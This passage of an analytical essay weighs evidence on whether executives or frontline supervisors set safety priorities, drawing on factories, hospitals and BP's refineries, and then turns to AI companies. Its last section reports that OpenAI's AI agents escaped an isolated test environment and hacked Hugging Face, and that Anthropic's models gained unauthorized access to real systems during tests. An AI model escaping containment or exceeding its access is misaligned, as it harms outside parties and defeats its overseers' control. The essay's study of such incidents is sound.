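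Reverse causation can also distort the comparison between executives and supervisors. Suppose an operator's injury leads all ten members of her team to rate both their supervisor and top management one point lower. The team's group-level climate score falls by one point, but the organization-level score, averaged over the plant's 110 workers, falls by only 0.09. Injuries will then seem much more closely linked to supervisors than to executives, although the accident lowered opinions of both equally. Zohar and Luria recorded behaviour rather than injuries, but teams that work unsafely tend to have more accidents, so the same bias could affect their comparison.

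### Following the same workplaces over time

Researchers can get some evidence about the order of events by surveying people more than once. In *Lagged Relationships between a Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Heritage, 2012), employees of an Australian oil and gas company rated their managers, supervisors and co-workers and reported their own near misses and injuries in two successive years.

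Teams that rated their supervisor's commitment to safety higher in the first year reported fewer near misses in the second. Managers' commitment was also associated with fewer near misses (−0.42), but the comparison covered only nine facilities and the result was not significant. The test for supervisors used 49 teams and was much more likely to detect a relationship, so the difference between the two results does not show that supervisors matter more.

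Heritage then compared several models of how the levels might be connected. In the first year's data, a model in which managers affected incidents only through supervisors and co-workers fitted better than one that added a direct path from managers to incidents overall. Adding a direct path from managers to near misses alone improved the fit further. That path also appeared when Heritage used first-year climate to predict second-year incidents, but not in the second year's data alone. The path from supervisors to incidents appeared in all three analyses.

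This broadly supports the view that most of the managers' influence goes through supervisors, but the replication is imperfect. Because there were so few facilities, Heritage had to average the ratings of managers within each team instead of across each facility. The scores for managers and supervisors therefore came from the same handful of people, whose supervisor may well have shaped their view of the managers. The model that predicted the second year's incidents from the first year's climate used data from only 45 teams.

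Heritage also ran the three-step test with managers' scores averaged by facility, as Zohar and Luria's theory requires, and the results only partly supported mediation. Managers' and supervisors' commitment each predicted near misses on its own. When both were in the model, the estimated variation between facilities fell to zero, leaving none for managers' commitment to explain. Heritage took this to mean that differences between teams mattered far more than differences between facilities.

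Near misses were self-reported, so one counts only if someone notices it and is willing to report it. People may be more willing under a supervisor who takes safety seriously. This would make good supervisors look worse than they are, so the link between supervisors and near misses may be stronger than the thesis suggests.

The clearest evidence on timing comes from another trucking study, *Outcomes of Safety Climate in Trucking* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers surveyed 481 drivers at a large American company twice, two years apart, and six months after the second survey they counted the working days the drivers had lost to road injuries. Drivers who rated top management higher in the first survey tended to rate their supervisor higher in the second. Those who rated their supervisor higher tended to drive more safely, and safer drivers tended to lose fewer days.

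Lee and colleagues concluded that executives influence drivers by influencing their supervisors. The sequence fits that conclusion, and lost days are a better outcome measure than drivers' opinions of their own driving. But all 481 drivers worked for the same company and had the same executives, so their ratings of top management differed because they had different opinions of the same people or were treated differently by them.

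The study shows that a driver who thinks well of the executives is likely to think well of her supervisor two years later. This could happen because executives changed how supervisors behave, or because a driver who trusts the company gives the next supervisor the benefit of the doubt. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow many companies while their executives' priorities changed, or persuade executives to change their priorities and see whether supervisors changed theirs too.

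## What changed when researchers intervened with supervisors or with executives

In an experiment, researchers decide who changes and when, so they can test whether strict supervisors make a team safe. Surveys can't settle that question. Zohar (2014), a set of conference slides, cites this as an advantage of field experiments over correlations.

Suppose researchers randomly pick 13 of a company's 26 supervisors and coach them to talk more about safety. Strict supervisors and dangerous machines are equally likely to be in either half. A slow month or a new regulation affects both halves alike. If the coached teams then become safer than the others by more than chance would explain, the coaching caused the difference.

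Experiments are harder to run with executives than with supervisors, because researchers would have to randomly assign companies rather than teams. In the best-known trials with executives, researchers changed how often hospital leaders visited the wards, which was easier to arrange.

### Feedback on what supervisors talk about

Zohar's 2002 trial, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, compared two sets of 18 work groups in one metal-processing company. Interviewers asked workers at random times to describe their latest exchange with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors in the first set learned how often their exchanges had concerned safety. Supervisors in the second set received no feedback.

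The share of exchanges about safety soon rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in these groups and their safety climate improved, while the other 18 groups did not change. However, the section managers above the supervisors received the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority.

Zohar and Luria repeated the programme in three plants for their 2003 paper, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in all. They took measurements for two months before the programme, ran it for three months and followed up for another four. Twice a week, researchers visited each group, either to observe how safely people worked or to hand out a short form about recent exchanges with the supervisor. Supervisors received their results every two weeks.

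| Plant or section | Exchanges about safety, before | Exchanges about safety, end of follow-up | Unsafe behaviour, end of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | 35% | 70% | near zero |
| Oil canning and distribution | 25% | 65% | near zero |
| Baked goods | 54% | 68% | near zero |
| Milk products | 15% | nearly 50% | about 30% |

Unsafe behaviour started at about 20% in oil refining, 30% in canning and distribution, and 16% in the baked goods plant. Zohar and Luria measured climate only at the refinery, where it improved significantly.

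None of the three plants had a control group, so anything else that changed during those nine months could have contributed to the improvement. Zohar and Luria cite strong correlations over time between supervisors' safety talk and unsafe behaviour, from −0.57 to −0.91, but any two quantities will correlate strongly if one rises steadily while the other falls. The 2002 trial, which had 18 comparison groups, is better evidence that the programme caused the improvement.

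Of the behaviours observed in the milk plant, keeping doors shut was the most troublesome to do properly and improved the least, which fits the theory that people weigh the immediate drawbacks and benefits of working safely. Keeping the doors shut meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every doorway. Many workers jammed them open instead, and they still did so about 40% of the time at the end.

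### Coaching foremen on Danish building sites

*Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes how Pete Kines and colleagues adapted the method for construction. They coached four foremen at two large companies and compared their work gangs with those of three other foremen. The coached foremen had eight sessions, one every two weeks, on bringing safety into everyday conversation. They also learned what share of their recent exchanges were about safety. The other foremen knew only that researchers were measuring what they talked about.

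Foremen spoke with their workers several times a day, but at the start workers recalled safety coming up in only 6% to 16% of these exchanges. Safety talk increased about sevenfold in one of the two coached groups, but the increase in the other was too small to be significant by itself.

Each week the researchers also checked whether items such as scaffolding and protective equipment on the sites met safety requirements. The share that met them rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other, with no significant trend in the three control groups. Follow-up lasted 16 weeks after the coaching ended. Talk about production and quality did not decline.

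Safety improved in both groups, but conversation clearly increased in only one, so conversation may not fully explain the improvement. Railings and coverings improved most, and a foreman can have a railing repaired without discussing it with most of his workers.

The trial included more than 22,000 observations but compared only five groups, two of which were coached. Even if Kines and colleagues had randomly chosen which two to coach, those two would have had a one in ten chance of improving the most without any effect from the coaching.

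The evidence on climate is weaker still. Only one coached group improved, and on only one of the questionnaire's seven dimensions. With 14 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance of at least one false positive. EU-OSHA nevertheless concludes that better communication between managers and workers will always improve safety at any workplace, but five groups are far too few to support such a general claim.

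### Two meetings and a bar graph

The strongest supervisor trial is Zohar and Polachek's *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (2014), which covered 364 workers in 26 teams at a company that builds sections of large steel and aluminium structures. The researchers used a random number generator to assign 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so they moved him to the control group and randomly chose a replacement.

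The procedure was cheap and simple:

1. Over three weeks, students phoned seven to nine workers in every team at random times of the working day.
2. The students asked each worker about the last exchange with the supervisor. Workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor, from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high).
3. In the next three weeks, a graduate student with about an hour's training met each supervisor in the feedback group for 30 to 45 minutes. The supervisor saw a graph with three bars, one for each topic, and the average for the other supervisors in the group.
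4. The student helped the supervisor read the graph and explained that workers may hear a different message from the one he means to send.
5. The supervisor chose a target for each bar. The student gave no advice on what the target should be or how to reach it.
6. The researchers repeated the calls and the meetings over the next six weeks, and this time the supervisor could compare his new scores with his old ones.

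Students also phoned workers in the control teams, but those teams' supervisors saw no results until the project ended. Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before and after the programme. Two outside consultants, who did not know which teams were controls, inspected the hazards that each team could control.

The last column of the table shows how much more the feedback teams changed than the control teams.

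| Measure (scale) | Feedback teams | Control teams | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety to the supervisor (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 | +0.73 |
| Importance of speed to the supervisor (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Safe behaviour, self-reported (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 | +0.21 |
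| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Consultants' inspection (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 | +1.92 |

The first two rows compare the two rounds of phone calls, so supervisors' messages had already changed after one meeting. Safety climate improved by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for two short conversations. The inspection result matters most because the consultants checked fire risks and protective equipment, so supervisors could not have improved it merely by mentioning safety more often.

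Safe behaviour also improved in the control teams. Zohar and Polachek suggest that the phone calls and contact with the other teams had made these workers think about safety. If so, the feedback had a larger effect than the table shows.

Three of the four published averages for teamwork messages are below 1, the lowest rating workers could give, so either the averages or the description of the scale must be wrong. Zohar's slides also list 14 groups on each side, while the article lists 13. Neither problem affects the climate or inspection scores, which came from separate data.

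More importantly, the trial did not measure output. Supervisors stressed speed much less, and workers reported a lighter load. If the teams also produced less, the company's executives might not have tolerated the change for long. Zohar and Luria had told managers in the 2003 plants that productivity did not suffer, but supervisors there may not have stressed speed any less.

We also don't know how long the improvement lasted, because the researchers had to cancel their plan to measure again after a year when the company changed owners. From casual conversations, they had the impression that the effect had persisted for at least some participants.

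### Executives who visit the wards

Many hospitals send executives to the wards to ask staff what worries them about patient safety. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, randomly assigned 23 clinical units of one teaching hospital to receive such visits or not. One of six executives visited each unit in the first group every four weeks, for a total of three visits. The hospital acted on staff's suggestions where it could.

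A summary of the trial, *Executive walk rounds are a promising tool for improving the safety climate*, reports no significant difference in safety climate between visited and unvisited units when all staff are counted. The "promising" result is that nurses who had taken part in a visit scored 81.01 afterwards, compared with 74.88 for nurses in the control units.

But the researchers randomized units, not nurses, so the nurses who joined in may have been those who already thought well of management or who had time to talk because their shift was well staffed. All 23 units also had the same executives. If an executive heard about a faulty pump on one ward and replaced that model throughout the hospital, the control units would benefit too, and the trial would miss that part of the effect.

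Later studies suffered from hospitals dropping out. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, describes a study in which seven hospitals tried to introduce visits. Only two carried them through, and climate improved in both. Hospitals that can keep up such a programme are probably better managed than those that cannot, so the visits may not have caused the improvement.

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, avoided part of this problem by recruiting 92 American hospitals and randomly choosing 24 of them to run an 18-month programme. (This is Anita Tucker, not the Sean Tucker who surveyed organizations in Saskatchewan.) Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, spent half an hour to two hours watching work in a ward or operating area. They could also hold an open meeting with staff about safety.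 Afterwards they met the area's manager and some of its staff to decide which problems to tackle. A full cycle took about three months per area.

Tucker and Singer measured success by asking nurses, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether quality and safety were improving. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the visited areas and stayed at 3.8 in the same kinds of area elsewhere. After adjusting for the areas' starting scores and for differences such as hospital size, they estimated that the programme lowered the rating by a statistically significant 0.17 points.

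That is a small harm, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes across visited areas. It may not have been a harm to patients, but the hospitals would not share the records of safety incidents that could show this. A nurse may become more critical of her ward after executives ask her to list its dangers, even though nothing there has got worse. Drop-outs also weaken the result, because the analysis leaves out the four of 24 hospitals that did not complete the programme and the 20 of 68 control hospitals that did not answer the second survey.

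Even so, the result is a useful check on surveys of the same practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Executive walk-rounds boost safety culture, reduce front-line worker burnout* reports a survey of 44 neonatal intensive care units in which more feedback from executives' visits was associated with a better safety culture. Units with a good culture may be better at arranging visits and reporting back, although the headline presents the better culture as an effect of the visits.

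### When visits helped and when they did harm

The programme's effect on nurses' ratings varied across the visited areas, from a rise of 1.33 points to a fall of 2.25. Tucker and Singer found that ratings rose more where a larger share of the solved problems had been easy ones, and where the hospital had made senior managers responsible for a larger share of the problems. Solving the most serious problems first made no detectable difference.

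In one ward that improved, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at once. Senior managers saw this for themselves and agreed with staff on a larger room. In an emergency department that got worse, staff complained of long waits for laboratory results. The manager spent the whole meeting asking them to rank their complaints, and the department solved none of them. The safety officer of another hospital said the programme raises people's awareness, and a lack of results then becomes "a bone of contention". Singer later told Relias Media, in *Popularity of safety walks surges*, that hospitals unwilling to commit wholeheartedly should do something else.

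Tucker and Singer seem to overstate these associations. They write that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of easy problems (27 percentage points) went with a gain of 1.0 point, and that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of problems senior managers took responsibility for (23 percentage points) went with a gain of 0.79. But these figures are the regression coefficients, which appear to describe a move from no problems to all of them. If so, the gains would be 0.27 points (1.00 × 0.27) and 0.18 points (0.79 × 0.23). A hospital whose senior managers took responsibility for a share of problems 23 percentage points above average would then roughly cancel the programme's average harm of 0.17 points.

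The researchers' explanation is that nurses respond to action, not to the mere presence of senior managers. This is plausible, and areas that received more visits did slightly worse, though that could be chance. But if so, ratings should also have risen more where hospitals solved a larger share of the problems, and the study found no clear sign of this (estimate 0.12, standard error 0.33). The researchers also didn't assign these conditions at random, and a hospital whose chief executive takes charge of fixing a broken lift may be better run in other ways that affect ratings.

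### Whether the supervisor programmes changed two levels at once

Feedback to supervisors improved climate, behaviour or both in every company described above, while visits by executives had no overall effect in one trial and a slightly negative effect in the other. These results seem to favour working with supervisors, but higher managers also supported the supervisor programmes, and in some of them did much more.

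In the plants from the 2003 study, section managers told each supervisor every two weeks how he ranked against the others on safety and whether they approved. They asked him to explain his ranking and set him a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers received summaries in their regular meetings, and the researchers told everyone from the start that the new practice would become normal policy.

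Safety talk in the refinery and the milk plant kept increasing after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria see this as a sign that managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. If they are right, the most lasting part of the improvement depended on the managers above the supervisors.

The differences between the plants also suggest that pressure from above matters. In the baked goods plant, where a multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently taken a majority stake, 54% of exchanges already concerned safety before the programme began. In the milk plant, which was under no such pressure, the figure was 15%. The milk plant's managers also put less pressure on supervisors during the programme, and at the end its workers still behaved unsafely about 30% of the time.

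That comparison has weaknesses. Safety talk rose by about 35 percentage points in the milk plant, as much as in oil refining, so the plant ended lower mainly because it started lower. Its supervisors had little safety training and were also trying to improve quality at the general manager's request.

Zohar and Polachek's trial separates the influence of executives from that of supervisors much better. The manufacturing manager, a member of the company's top management, announced the project to all 26 supervisors and said that management supported it, so the announcement cannot explain why only half the teams improved so much. The researchers also kept each supervisor's results confidential, so managers could not reward or punish supervisors for them.

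Supervisors of the control teams heard a senior manager's announcement but received no feedback, so their teams' results are a rough test of the announcement alone. Those teams' safety climate scores rose by only 0.10, and their inspection scores fell slightly. However, a single announcement is a very weak use of an executive's power, and the supervisors of every team heard it, which left no comparison group.

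So supervisors can make their teams safer without their bosses checking up on them, but the trial did not test whether they could do so against their bosses' wishes. If the manufacturing manager had told the 26 supervisors that they would lose their jobs over late orders, the 13 with bar graphs might have chosen different targets.

### Whether ward visits test what executives can do

The argument that executives set safety priorities is based on their control of budgets, deadlines and promotions, and the hospital programmes changed little of this. None of them reduced the number of patients per nurse or made a manager's promotion depend on safety. The trials tested the much narrower question of whether attention from executives improves safety climate.

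Tucker and Singer's programme led hospitals to spend some money on solutions, including a window coating for patients' privacy, new lighting and hiring staff to move patients. The researchers found no link between the estimated cost of an area's solutions and the change in nurses' ratings. This is slight evidence against the view that spending is what counts, but it covers only 24 areas in eight hospitals, and the researchers had to guess the costs because the hospitals had not recorded them.

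The two kinds of programme also differed greatly in how often they reached staff. If a supervisor speaks to an operator three times a day, a 12-week programme can affect 180 exchanges. Senior managers made an average of 3.4 visits to each area, and a nurse on night shift may have missed them all. Based on the argument from frequent consequences, we would expect the supervisors' programme to do better, even if executives have more influence through other means.

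The studies also measured different outcomes. Zohar and Polachek asked workers about their supervisor's commitment to safety, which was what the feedback aimed to change. Their consultants left out hazards that depended on senior management. Tucker and Singer asked about the performance of a whole work area. We therefore cannot directly compare the gain of 0.51 with the loss of 0.17.

### Newer trials

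Later research has continued to focus more on supervisors than on executives. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, by Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, lists eight earlier intervention studies and notes that they concentrated on how supervisors deal with employees. One of the eight trained Canadian healthcare leaders for a single day, which does not in itself change budgets or deadlines. Schwatka and colleagues (2019) report that the leaders became more confident about promoting safety than a control group did, and that their employees noticed better safety leadership.

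Two publications from 2025 come from randomized trials, but neither shows who sets the safety priorities that staff act on. *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying* measured psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished. Employees' psychological safety with their supervisors rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the intervention group and fell by the same amount in the control group. People who feel free to speak may report more hazards, but the result does not show how they rank safety against speed.

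*Shaping a positive occupational safety climate in general practice teams* reports results from a survey that preceded a trial in doctors' practices. Supervisors' support for safety was one of the main factors associated with a good safety climate. However, in a practice whose owner also supervises the staff, the executive and the supervisor are the same person.

*A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (2026), from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, groups interventions in industry by the trait of safety culture they address. Comparing executives with supervisors would require grouping the interventions by which managers changed their behavior. It would also require trials that randomly assigned companies to a costly change, such as later delivery dates, and then randomly assigned their supervisors to receive feedback. Such a trial could show whether feedback such as a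 bar graph still makes a team safer when a deadline is close.

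## Whether findings from factories apply to AI research

Most people in the surveys and trials covered so far run machines, drive trucks, put up buildings or nurse patients. Suppose a tester at an AI company has to find out whether a new model will help people who ask for something dangerous. Two days before release, the model gives her a few odd answers that would take a week to follow up. Her team lead can tell her to follow them up or to "note it and move on", much as a supervisor in a bottling plant can insist on a check or waive it. But the tester is in no danger herself, no procedure specifies how odd an answer has to be before she follows it up, and she could probably find another job within a month.

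Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is less of a special case than many in the field assume. They write that conditions that preceded past disasters, such as constant rush, short-term financial thinking and a dislike of bad news, are widespread in information technology. Their argument draws on past accidents, not a survey of AI companies. It gives a reason to expect similar pressures at AI companies, but no reason to expect that staff there will respond to the same level of management as factory workers do.

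### Less routine work

Research has fewer fixed procedures than production, which should give supervisors more discretion. In the plants that Zohar and Luria surveyed, supervisors seemed to have slightly more discretion when work was less routine. If so, team leads in AI research should have more influence than supervisors on a production line.

However, some of that discretion may go to the tester rather than her team lead. A table of test results does not show whether she tried hard to make the model misbehave or stopped at the first reassuring answer. To find out, the team lead has to read some of what the model wrote, and if he never does, he leaves her to decide how hard to test.

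Some work at an AI company is also routine. If the company runs the same tests with the same pass marks before every release, a team lead has little to interpret. The lack of routine therefore gives team leads more influence over safety priorities mainly in open-ended research.

### Harm that the team never sees

A tester who skips a test puts strangers at risk, unlike a factory operator who reaches into a running machine and risks her own hand. The tester may never find out if someone is harmed. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that allocated care to high-risk patients and used the cost of their past care to estimate how ill they were. Because the United States spends less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure introduced it, and they would not have learned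 this from anything that happened to them personally.

A factory worker's fear of injury can offset her supervisor's impatience. The tester has no such fear, so the reactions of the people around her, especially her team lead, should matter more in day-to-day work.

But when harm is rare, it is also hard for a team lead to learn from experience. Suppose that one skipped test in 500 would have caught a serious fault, and that each team skips 250 tests a year. Each team then has a 61% chance of getting through a year without missing a serious fault, so most team leads would conclude that skipping tests does no harm. A company with ten such teams would miss about five serious faults a year, and would have less than a 1% chance of missing none.

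Executives can collect reports from every team, so they are better placed than team leads to notice a pattern of faults, provided that the faults are discovered and team leads report them. If the harm is so rare that no company has experienced it, neither group can learn from experience.

### Experts with other job offers

AI researchers often know more about their own experiments than their managers do, so they can judge for themselves whether the company's reasons for releasing a model make sense. Many can also easily find other work, which gives them less reason to fear a team lead's criticism. Both facts should weaken the lead's influence.

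Executives may not gain the influence that team leads lose. If several researchers threaten to resign over a release, executives may have to change their plans, so staff can influence executives' priorities. Colleagues may also gain influence, since experts tend to care what other experts think of their work. So this difference probably weakens both levels of management, though team leads more than executives.

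### Decisions made only at the top

A team lead usually cannot decide whether to release a model. Executives decide that, and they also set the release date and the testing budget. Of the differences between factories and AI research, this one points most clearly to executives' influence. Release decisions resemble the noise and fire risks in the 36 plants, which executives seemed to affect mostly without the supervisors' help.

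Even so, the executives rely on what others tell them. If the team lead summarizes the tester's odd answers as "minor issues", the executives may release a model they would have held back if they had read the answers themselves.

### Hospital wards

Hospitals resemble AI companies in two of these respects. Much of the staff is highly trained, and the harm falls mainly on people other than the staff. *Healthcare climate* (Zohar, Livne, Tenne-Gazit and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 955 nurses in 69 wards of three hospitals, who rated the safety climate of both their hospital and their ward. Six months later, the researchers observed patient safety practices in each ward at five random times.

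Both climates predicted how safely nurses handled medication, with about equally strong evidence for each (Z = 2.65 for the hospital and 2.93 for the ward, where a value above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance). Safety was best where both climates were good and worst where both were poor, but a good ward climate could compensate for a poor hospital climate. This agrees with Zohar and Luria's later finding that some supervisors protect their teams from poor priorities higher up. The outcome here was observed behaviour rather than opinion.

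The study covered only three hospitals, so it provides little evidence about hospitals as whole organizations. Much of the variation in hospital climate was probably between wards that had the same executives but whose staff saw them differently. The study is therefore better evidence about what a good ward can do than about what executives can.

*Treatment Errors in Healthcare* reports that in 21 units of a general hospital, suitable safety procedures and clear, frequent safety information reduced treatment errors only where managers practised safety themselves. The researchers checked the results in 15 units of another hospital. An AI company's executives could likewise write a good testing procedure and see little benefit in teams whose leads ignore it.

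Differences in safety climate between hospital units may also matter in themselves. In *The Missing Link*, Lyon (2007) found that, among 59 hospitals from one non-profit system, those whose units differed more in safety climate complied less with procedures for treating heart attacks. A heart attack patient may pass through several units, so one careless unit can undo the work of the others. An AI model also passes between teams that train it, test it and prepare it for release. But poor management could produce both uneven climates and poor compliance, so the finding does not show that making the units more alike would help.

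Staff must also be willing to admit mistakes. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared survey answers from 91 American hospitals with a composite of patient safety indicators, which are signs in patients' records that something may have gone wrong. Hospitals with a better overall climate had fewer such events, as did those whose staff reported less shame and blame. The comparison was made at roughly one time, so the influence may also run the other way, with fewer mishaps giving people less to blame one another for.

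### University laboratories

A university laboratory resembles AI research more than a hospital ward does. Its principal investigator, the academic in charge, typically chooses the projects, recruits the researchers and judges their work. A student who wants a good reference has a strong reason to adopt the principal investigator's view of safety, whatever the university's president says.

This may not support the supervisors' case, because a principal investigator often also raises the money and sets the deadlines, which executives do in a factory. A team lead in an AI company may have to meet a release date he did not choose, so he could have much less influence than a principal investigator.

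### Five refineries under one chief executive

Refineries are a better comparison for rare disasters. In March 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel studied process safety, which means preventing explosions, fires and leaks rather than falls and vehicle accidents. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 people working at BP's five US refineries answered its survey.

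All five refineries had the same chief executive, John Browne. Each figure in the table is the percentage of people who gave the answer unfavourable to safety, averaged over eight of the survey's 65 statements. The eight statements concern whether production comes before safety, whether staff can raise concerns and challenge managers, and whether managers look for someone to blame.

| Refinery | Operators | Engineers | Operations managers |
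|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Carson | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Whiting | 19% | 9% | 7% |
| Texas City | 33% | 18% | 11% |
| Toledo | 43% | 20% | 13% |

Operators at Toledo gave unfavourable answers about four times as often as operators at Cherry Point. The accident may have lowered opinions at Texas City, but Toledo's results were even worse. Safety climates can evidently differ widely under the same chief executive.

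This does not show that supervisors caused the differences. Cherry Point and Carson had belonged to another oil company, ARCO, and their good safety cultures largely predated BP's ownership. Cherry Point was also smaller, and most of its managers and workers lived in the same community. The Baker Panel thought that frequent changes of plant manager had weakened safety elsewhere. In six years, Toledo had five plant managers and Texas City had eight.

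Carson's history suggests how much a plant manager, who is a middle manager, can achieve with support from above. After three serious incidents at the refinery in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, made clear he would not tolerate another. He encouraged people to report concerns without fear and got ARCO to pay for improvements. Many staff credited him with turning the refinery around. Their account fits the view that each level depends on the other, since the turnaround took both ARCO's money and a manager at the refinery who insisted on safety.

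### Managers' rosier view

At every refinery, operations managers had a better opinion of safety than operators did. The gap was under 4 percentage points at Cherry Point but about 30 at Toledo, and it was widest where operators thought worst of safety. This is partly because so few people at Cherry Point gave unfavourable answers that a large gap was impossible there. Managers were also partly rating themselves, for instance when asked whether "refinery management" put safety first in its actions.

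Engineers are the group most like AI researchers. Their answers were closer to the managers' than to the operators', perhaps because they had more status or spent less time near the hazards. Some feared speaking up despite their expertise. At Toledo, 30% of engineers said they could not challenge refinery management over process safety without negative consequences, and 19% said the same about their own supervisor.

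Full-time safety staff may see problems that managers miss. At Texas City, 30% of safety staff and 29% of operators disagreed that refinery management put safety first through actions rather than slogans, compared with 6% of operations managers.

Bad news can also fail to reach senior executives. At Toledo, 25% of operators felt unable to challenge their supervisor safely, but 52% felt unable to challenge refinery management. An operator there might tell her supervisor about a hazard but nobody above him. BP's reporting system then combined the refineries' figures, so formal reports to managers of the whole refining and marketing business no longer showed each refinery separately.

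### What the panel attributed to BP's leaders

The Baker Panel concluded that BP's executives had emphasized personal safety, such as avoiding falls and road accidents, and neglected process safety. As injury rates fell, the executives wrongly believed that the refineries were also controlling the risk of a major accident. The Texas City plant manager's performance contract for 2005 set health, safety and environmental targets for injuries, serious vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. Of these, only oil spills were even arguably related to process safety.

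At Whiting, the panel's consultants found excess pressure above rupture disks, thin plates designed to burst before the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous. The problem had appeared in quarterly logs for the previous two years, at seven of eight disks on one tower, but had not been corrected in daily work. BP quickly fixed it after the consultants judged it an imminent hazard. Until then, each quarter without an accident could have made the readings seem less worrying.

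BP's executives also put pressure on budgets. Maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. After the two companies merged, BP challenged each refinery to cut its budget by another 25% without endangering the plant. At least one senior manager said progress towards this cut became a milestone in plant managers' performance contracts. The panel did not find enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

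The panel judged that BP's refineries would probably have been safer if Browne had shown as much commitment to process safety as to climate change. No survey can test that, but the contracts and budgets make it plausible. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident itself, found deficiencies at all levels of BP. It recommended that BP add a director with process safety expertise to its board and that senior executives improve incident reporting.

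There are two reasons not to attribute everything to executives. First, the panel had to assess corporate oversight as well as safety culture, so it was bound to look closely at executives. Second, Cherry Point maintained a strong culture under the same executives. Its staff were even hostile to some corporate safety programmes. This hostility protected them from poor priorities but may also have kept out good ideas. The panel found that all five refineries tolerated some serious departures from safe practice, so a good local culture offered only partial protection.

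BP had also given plant managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. Executives therefore partly determine how much supervisors and middle managers decide. If executives at an AI company say "use your judgment" about testing, team leads will probably have a lot of influence over it, whether or not the executives intended that.

### Predictions for an AI company

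None of these findings comes from an AI company, so every prediction below is somewhat uncertain. In the list, "extrapolation" marks predictions that also depend on an untested assumption about how AI research resembles other work.

1. Teams with the same executives will differ substantially in how highly they rank safety. Teams in the 36 plants and BP's five refineries did.
2. Managers will rate safety climate higher than the people who build and test models, as BP's operations managers did compared with operators. The gap may be smaller than in a refinery if researchers answer more like engineers (extrapolation).
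3. Where staff think executives give safety a low priority, teams with a good climate will still work more safely than other teams, but less safely than teams with good executives too. This follows from the study of 69 hospital wards.
4. A new testing procedure will reduce mistakes mainly in teams whose leads follow it themselves, as procedures did in the 21 hospital units.
5. Team leads will influence open-ended research more than standard tests with fixed pass marks (extrapolation). The finding on routine work comes from factories, and the effect there was small.
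6. Executives who judge safety by frequent, easily counted problems will become overconfident about rare, severe ones (extrapolation). BP made this mistake with injury rates, but a single company cannot show how common it is.
7. Companies whose teams differ widely in safety climate will make more mistakes in work that passes between teams (extrapolation). Lyon found a similar pattern in the treatment of heart attacks.
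8. Executives' priorities will predict whether a company delays a risky release better than team leads' priorities will (extrapolation). The closest finding is that executives in the 36 plants seemed to affect engineering hazards directly. If companies with similar executives made very different release decisions depending on how candidly team leads reported test results, this prediction would be wrong.

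## What is known about executives and team leads at AI companies

Outsiders know how AI companies rank safety against speed mainly from the companies' own reports, news articles and statements by former employees. Most of this evidence dates from 2026 and concerns two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody gathered it to compare executives with team leads, but it shows who made some important decisions and what some staff thought of those decisions.

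Much of what is known about executives and team leads at AI companies stems from one accident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, hundreds of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests.

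A team lead can amplify, filter or contradict a policy from above. Executives mostly set the policy, so the closest equivalent question for them is whether their actions match their stated priorities.

### Pauses in training and testing

After the accident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company moved staff to security and safety work and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, which set back its research considerably. No team lead could have ordered all this. Because OpenAI accepted that setback, the pause shows that safety was an enacted priority and not just a declared one, which supports what the company says about safety.

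The pause is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Executives who cared only about the company's reputation might have paused too. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

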